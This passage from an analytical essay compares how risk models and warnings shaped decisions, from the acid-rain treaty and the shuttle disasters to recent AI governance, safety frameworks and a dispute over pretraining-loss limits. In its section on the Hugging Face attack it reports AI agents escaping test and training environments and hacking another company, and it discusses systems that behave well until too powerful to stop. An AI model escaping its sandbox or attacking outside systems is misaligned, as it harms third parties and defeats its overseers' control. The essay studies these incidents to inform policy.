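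An invented example shows why this mattered. Countries A and B each emit 100 tonnes of sulphur. A tenth of A's sulphur and a twentieth of B's fall on a sensitive forest, so the forest receives 15 tonnes but can absorb only 6. Cutting a tonne of emissions costs $100 in A and $80 in B.

| Plan | Tonnes cut in A | Tonnes cut in B | Cost | Fall in sulphur on the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each country cuts 30% | 30 | 30 | $5,400 | 4.5 tonnes |
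| Only A cuts | 54 | 0 | $5,400 | 5.4 tonnes |

The second plan closes 60% of the gap between what the forest receives and what it can absorb, while equal cuts costing the same close 50%. But A pays the whole cost of the second plan. If A's government had first heard of the model when it produced this answer, the government would have had good reason to attack it.

The European governments had done much of the arguing beforehand. They had agreed to base the new treaty on critical loads, and their own experts had helped to map them. National officials supplied data on energy and costs, and an official task force compared RAINS with two rival models. Governments could still dispute the calculations of who should cut most, but they had already accepted the method and checked their own figures. The treaty, signed in Oslo in June 1994, set a different limit for each country, guided by a scenario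 that closed 60% of the gap.

Some governments promised less than the scenario required, and some of the promised cuts would have happened anyway because Britain's power companies were switching from coal to gas and heavy industry in eastern Europe was collapsing. Scientists had been warning about acid rain since the late 1960s and governments had accepted the danger, so RAINS was not needed to persuade anyone that the problem was real. It helped governments decide how much to do and who should do it.

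### What differed between the cases

| Case | Had decision makers accepted the method? | Was it within its tested range? | Who had to prove their case? | Was an action ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | Critics disputed it from the start | Not for the total risk | Mostly people who wanted new precautions | No, operators lacked clear instructions |
| Challenger | No agreed method for cold seals | No flights below 53°F | Engineers who wanted to wait | Yes, wait for warmer weather |
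| Columbia | Yes | No, the foam was 400 times too large | Engineers who wanted photographs | Photographs yes, rescue no |
| Imperial College model | Mostly, among official advisers | Only partly, for a new virus | People who wanted restrictions | No plan for a lockdown |
| RAINS | Yes, with governments' own data | Largely, since scientists measured sulphur | Governments had already agreed to cut | Yes, cleaner fuel and filters |

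Five cases can't show how much each of these conditions matters, and RAINS differs from the disasters in other ways, above all because decision makers had years rather than hours. But Challenger isolates the burden of proof fairly well, because the contractor reversed its recommendation overnight while the flight data stayed the same. Suppose that a launch needs less than a 1% chance of disaster when managers must show that it is safe, and that stopping it takes more than a 90% chance when engineers must show that it is dangerous. Any estimate between 1% and 90% then stops the launch under the first rule and allows it under the second. Dalal's 13% is in that range, and so is Christiano's 10% chance of an AI takeover. A model that moved Christiano's figure to 5% or 20% wouldn't change the decision under either rule, so whoever decides which side must prove its case will often affect the outcome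 more than whoever builds the model.

(A strict demand for proof of safety has a cost too. Nobody could have proved that a shuttle flight was 99.9% safe, and a rule that required it would have ended the programme. Some people would want such a rule for superintelligent AI, but they should say openly that it is a ban.)

Estimating beyond the tested range is a more serious problem for AI than for shuttle tiles. General-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, as Jackson and colleagues note, and each new system is more capable than those that supplied the data. An alarming estimate from outside the tested range doesn't prove danger, but it shouldn't be dismissed. At NASA it should have been a reason to take the photographs. For an AI company, the equivalent would be a further test or an outside inspection before release, which would cost a small fraction of what a long pause would.

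Accepting a method beforehand helped in the sulphur talks because governments had examined it closely. NASA had also accepted Crater, but the managers who relied on its reputation did not know its limits, so their acceptance made a doubtful conclusion sound official. If governments and AI companies agree on a risk model before they know whose product it will rate as dangerous, they should also write down which systems the model covers and what they will do when a new system falls outside it.

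Even when policymakers accept a model, policy changes slowly if nobody has prepared a response. Britain's pandemic modellers had been meeting for nearly 15 years by 2020, but the national plan dated from 2011, concerned influenza and made no provision for a lockdown. Ministers had to design one while infections doubled every few days. In the sulphur talks, by contrast, power companies could already buy filters, and the treaty gave them years to install them. A pause in AI development is closer to the British case, since no government has ordered one and nobody has worked out how inspectors would check that companies had stopped.

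## What governments and AI companies have acted on

No government has ordered a pause in AI development, but governments and companies have made smaller decisions about AI risk, and most have given their reasons. They could draw on expert statements, models and forecasts, tests of what AI systems can do, and incidents in which a system caused trouble. If leaders found structured models much more persuasive than opinions, we would expect them to have cited models often when they acted.

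Governments and AI companies may not state their real reasons for acting, and different kinds of evidence tend to appear around the same time. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into another company's computers. A week later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter warning that AI might soon advance faster than people's ability to control it. Two days after that, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own. A politician who demanded answers in August could have been responding to any of these.

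### Signatures from parliamentarians

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligent AI, relies almost entirely on expert statements. Since late 2024, its staff have met British parliamentarians one at a time and asked them to sign a short text. Signatories ask for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and affirm that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. The text includes no probability of extinction and no explanation of how it would happen.

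Politicians and staffers who saw ControlAI's statement early on told the campaigners that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians had signed it by February 2026, and 125 by 5 May, according to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum co-written by lgonza. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the statement when they met ControlAI went on to sign it.

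The assessors declare a conflict of interest because some ControlAI staff founded their group. They compared ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns, but they had no control group of similar politicians who received no briefing or a different one. Politicians who agree to a meeting about AI are probably more worried about it than those who don't. Who delivers the warning may also matter more than what it says. ControlAI's British supporters sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures.

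ControlAI could have tested whether the form of the warning mattered by presenting a risk model in half of its roughly 160 meetings and the expert statement in the other half. With 80 politicians in each group, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 22 percentage points in how many signed. Detecting a smaller difference would have required more politicians.

Signing a statement falls well short of passing a law. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what a single lawmaker could do, and said that someone could go home fully aware of the problem and still not know what to do. Two debates in the House of Lords have followed the campaign. In March 2026 MPs from three parties proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the House of Commons had not considered it when the assessment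 appeared.

The number of supporters matters in Parliament, and ControlAI has far fewer than Friends of the Earth had in its campaign for a climate law, one of the campaigns in the comparison. Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs, or 64% of the House, to sign a motion for the law, and the Climate Change Act passed three and a half years after the campaign began. About 46 MPs, or 7%, had signed ControlAI's statement. The assessors also counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. ControlAI has therefore mostly persuaded people who don't have the power to order action.

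### Forecasts that reached the top

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI companies automate their own research and might lose control of the resulting systems. The writers used simulations to help set the dates, but they did not assign probabilities to the steps towards a takeover and combine them. The scenario is therefore closer to a detailed expert judgment than to a structured risk model.

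The following month, US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Asked whether the United States might need to pause, Vance replied that China might not pause too. His objection was to pausing, so a more precise probability of disaster would not have answered it. A model of what each country would do if the other slowed down might have answered it, but its builders would have had to guess the intentions of a few people in Beijing.

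In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts to earlier dates. All the contributors to the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Before the update, even the contributor with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The forecast doesn't give a probability of harm, so an official who believed it would still need to know what such systems were likely to do and what would be lost by slowing development.

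The European Union has gone furthest in asking for risk models. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise to model how serious risks could come about and to estimate their probability and severity. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The estimate can be a number, a score or a description in words, so a company could keep its promise without producing anything like SaferAI's dollar figures.

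European lawmakers decided in the AI Act that developers of the most powerful systems must assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the experts who drafted the Code chose modelling as one way to do it. As in the sulphur talks, the decision to act came before the modelling, and no model of AI catastrophe persuaded lawmakers to impose this duty.

### A veto and a smaller law

On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI systems to write safety plans and be able to shut their systems down. It would also have let the state sue those developers if their carelessness led to a catastrophe. Eminent scientists were divided, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supporting the bill and Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li opposing it, so Newsom could have cited experts in support of either decision.

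In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out AI systems by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them. He called instead for rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. By this account, he accepted the warning but disagreed with the bill's response to it. He also had political reasons for caution, since many leading AI companies are based in California and several had lobbied against the bill.

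Newsom asked a group of academics, including Li, for advice. In June 2025 they advised policymakers to consider modelling, simulation and tests as well as harms that have already happened. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

Better-organised evidence appeared between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53, as advocates of formal risk methods would expect. But SB 53 also requires much less of companies, and consists mostly of the kind of evidence-gathering rules that Casper and colleagues recommend. Newsom may have signed it more because it was less demanding than because the warning was stronger, and one governor's decisions on two bills aren't enough to tell.

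### When a test changes the argument

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) describes the same period from a company's side. Anthropic had expected for years that AI might help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but most policymakers judged AI by what it could already do and were hard to convince. It was also unclear what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have missed them. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, including SB 53 and similar ones in New York and Illinois.

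Amodei wrote that the evidence had become "undeniable" within the past few months and gave Claude Mythos Preview as the main example. Anthropic had restricted who could use this system because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Amodei now wanted the government to treat advanced AI somewhat like aircraft, with independent testers checking each system for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government would be able to block the release of any system that failed.

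A test result, unlike years of forecasts, apparently changed what Amodei thought a law could usefully include and what politicians would accept. It did not change his mind about whether AI was dangerous. Amodei heads a company that builds these systems and might cope with the rules better than a smaller rival, though that doesn't make the essay's argument wrong.

Amodei's essay also argues that governments might one day have to treat AI more like nuclear material, but for now should design rules for the dangers that are emerging and prepare to respond faster to new ones. This avoids imposing rules for a danger that never appears, but it works only if each new danger shows up in tests or small incidents before it does great harm, as cyber skills did. It would fail against a system that behaved well until it was too powerful to stop.

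### Safeguards that companies had promised in advance

AI companies have acted on capability thresholds, their version of a pre-agreed trigger. Anthropic's policy requires "ASL-3" safeguards, which are stricter than those on its earlier systems, for a system that could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. In May 2025 the company applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it could for earlier systems. Two months later OpenAI did much the same with an agent in ChatGPT, and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

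These decisions put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead, the reverse of what happened before the Challenger launch. Doubt about a test result counted as a reason for more safeguards. The decisions also caused little disruption. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on the day it announced the safeguards, mainly filters for dangerous questions and better protection against theft. The threshold triggered those measures, but this case is weak evidence of whether a company would accept months of delay.

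Some companies' safety frameworks may let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar system with weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined the frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, allowed or hinted at a comparison with competitors' systems. Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", but the company broadened the provision in October 2024. OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025, promising to announce any such change publicly and to remain more protective than the competitor.

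These provisions are sensible up to a point, because a company that keeps its strict safeguards when criminals can already get the same help elsewhere loses customers without making anyone much safer. But Williams and colleagues argue that a company would have to know how capable the rival's system is, how good its safeguards are, and whether weakening its own would add to the total risk. Anthropic was unsure about its own system in 2025, so it would have had even more trouble judging a rival's. Some harms also grow with the number of users. For example, dangerous medical advice from a chatbot hurts more people when a second company's chatbot gives it too.

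Small concessions can also compound. If companies take turns releasing systems, and each considers it acceptable for its system to be 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available, then after ten more releases the newest system is about 2.6 times as risky as the first (1.1¹⁰). Williams and colleagues observe that no airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

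### A threshold crossed on expectation

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Before the company said it had crossed this threshold, METR (2026), an outside organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report had said on the subject and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was of little use for judging the overall risk because of its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty in answering such questions accurately. METR also objected that the company had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

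On 5 November METR published a further assessment based on Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's systems were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the change. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up.

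Five days later Anthropic announced it had met its threshold. It did not say that METR's measurements had shown this. In a filing for its planned share sale, it said it was relying on the progress it expected from future systems and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current systems.

Of the recorded warnings about AI, this comes closest to a formal assessment followed by a decision. The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the company, but Anthropic had its own data all along and was going through a legal process in which companies are punished for leaving out bad news. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that an earlier version of Anthropic's prospectus had already warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company can include such a warning to protect itself from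 lawsuits without changing what it does.

Acting on expectation was still better than waiting for proof. If AI doubled the speed of research every six months and a company took three months to confirm that it had crossed its threshold, research would be about 40% faster by the time the company responded than when it crossed. But outsiders can't check an expectation as easily as a measurement, so a company could also use an expectation to argue that it had not yet crossed the threshold.

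### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) lists other incidents disclosed that summer by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and reporters who investigated a Chinese model.

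Officials reacted quickly. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. Campaigners asked for a federal investigation. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Apart from the lawsuit, these steps required almost nothing of the people who took them, but they make it harder for the company to maintain its own version of events.

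President Donald Trump and the heads of large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised to let independent auditors check their systems and to try to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The promise about hacking closely matches what went wrong in July. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it and described it as only a start.

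The attack was probably not the only reason for the accord. A Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and that 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Congressional elections were five weeks away. Political pressures may also explain why the accord was weak, since the president wanted the United States to lead in AI, and some of the industry's executives and investors were among the largest donors to a committee that supported him.

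OpenAI's executives had also dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's systems began hacking outside ones, according to a *New York Times* report that Basu mentions. In September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable systems "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) takes this from the company's own account, in which OpenAI also argues for rules that would bind its rivals. If both reports are right, the company ignored its employees' judgment and acted on an accident. But the accident was also better evidence, because it showed that such an escape could happen, so the case doesn't show that executives respond more to incidents than to equally informative opinions.

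Leaders can also learn the wrong lesson from an incident. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that companies' methods for isolating agents are unreliable, and that an attack like July's is ten times as likely if they are unreliable. After the attack, the minister should raise that 20% to 2/2.8, or about 71%. If the minister also thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will take over within ten years, and that such an attack is three times as likely if it will, that probability rises only to about 3%. The attack is therefore a strong argument for better isolation and a much weaker one for stopping AI development. It is almost no evidence about the risk from biological weapons, which politicians could easily neglect soon after a hacking incident.

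### What the decisions required

| Decision | Main evidence the decision makers had or cited | What they gave up or had to do |
|---|---|---|
| British parliamentarians sign ControlAI's statement | Statements by scientists and company heads | Took a public position that some might find odd |
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047, 2024 | Divided experts and no empirical analysis behind the bill | Nothing at once |
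| Anthropic strengthens safeguards for Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Tests that could not rule out the danger | Paid for filters and security |
| Newsom signs SB 53, 2025 | A report by academics | Risked a dispute with some companies |
| Companies sign the White House accord, 2026 | Incidents and public concern | Made voluntary promises |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable systems, 2026 | An escape during its own training | Lost time to competitors |
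| Anthropic says that it has met its acceleration threshold, 2026 | Expected progress | Made a damaging admission to investors |

None of these decision makers cited the probability of a catastrophe from a structured risk model. One reason is that few such models existed. SaferAI published its nine cybercrime scenarios only in late 2025. Risk models may still have influenced companies in ways outsiders can't see, because companies analyse how an attacker might use a system when they set capability thresholds.

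The company that made the largest known sacrifice paused after an incident of its own, and the person who could order the pause also controlled the systems that had failed. Leaders in the intelligence cases also acted fastest when they could order the response themselves. The list is a poor sample, though, because it includes only announced decisions. A company that quietly dropped a product after reading a risk model would not appear in it.

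### Practitioners without a procedure

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues finished a survey of American national security practitioners on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed the attack. They sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, including former senior officials and generals. The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%.

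These figures are much higher than most people would expect from generals and diplomats, but "outside human control" can mean a brief escape or a permanent takeover. Only about one in four respondents put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10% or more, so roughly six in ten must have thought that a loss of control was fairly likely but would probably not lead to one.

Respondents also gave the level of catastrophe risk they would accept. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the actual risk at or above their own limit. Many of those limits must have been below 10%, because few respondents put the risk itself that high. The 61% includes people whose estimate equalled their limit, which is probably common when people answer in round numbers. It therefore doesn't establish the report's statement that most respondents think the risk already exceeds what they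 accept.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with money from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. The think tank's staff recruited respondents through professional networks and asked them to suggest others, so people who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part. Naming the loss of control in the question may also have raised the answers, as in Friedman's surveys.

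Respondents' views on what would happen after a warning matter more here and depend less on exact probabilities. Respondents said that no institution had a mechanism for acting on a sign that people were losing control of AI. Asked about the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose the speed of the response, 48% laws and regulations, and 38% coordination between government and companies. Asked whether operators could detect and stop an agent that had exceeded its limits, 26% thought it difficult or impossible, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was set up.

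Under the cost-loss rule, people should want action when their estimate is above their limit. Most of these practitioners' estimates were above or close to their limits before the summer's incidents. A more rigorous model might have narrowed the spread between 15% and 75%, but nobody would have learned from it whom to call or what that person was allowed to switch off. This supports the view that preparing a response matters more than improving the warning, although the evidence is practitioners' opinions about their institutions, not a test of those institutions.

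### The argument over perplexity

Many people who want to slow AI development need a measure of when companies should slow down, and OpenAI has proposed one. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. If the model always gives the correct next piece a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. At 50%, its perplexity is 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss. A lower loss means better prediction.

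In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to 2022. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and that no company cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its systems had reached a stated level. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

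As a warning sign, this has some advantages over a panel's opinion. It is a single number that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about catastrophe, and it changes when the danger may be changing. Pachocki published the figures even though competitors can learn from them how OpenAI is doing. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, endorsed the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

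However, perplexity doesn't measure the probability of harm or show how a harm would happen, and researchers can't yet say which dangerous ability will appear at which score. As with a benchmark score, someone still has to judge how the number relates to a danger.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to collaborate and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it. Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes a system capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a system learns from rewards for doing tasks well, and developers may reward behaviour they did not intend.

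OpenAI's own systems support the first objection. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss alone would have treated them as equals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the systems improved enormously.

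Comparing companies is even harder because, as Mowshowitz explains, the score depends on how a model divides text into pieces and on the text that the testers choose. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own computer code, so the same score at another company would not mean the same thing. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful, and suggests that companies begin by publishing how their own scores change over time. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher at METR, who calls it a natural measure to track and set limits on.

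OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than their exchange might suggest. Both published figures they would normally keep secret and say they want to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. But each has a commercial interest in which measure is chosen. A limit on pretraining does less harm to a company that is better at the later stages of training, and outsiders can't tell which company that is. Governments had examined the RAINS model closely before they signed the sulphur treaty, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have only just begun to share their figures with each other.

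A better measure would not settle where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not answer these questions.
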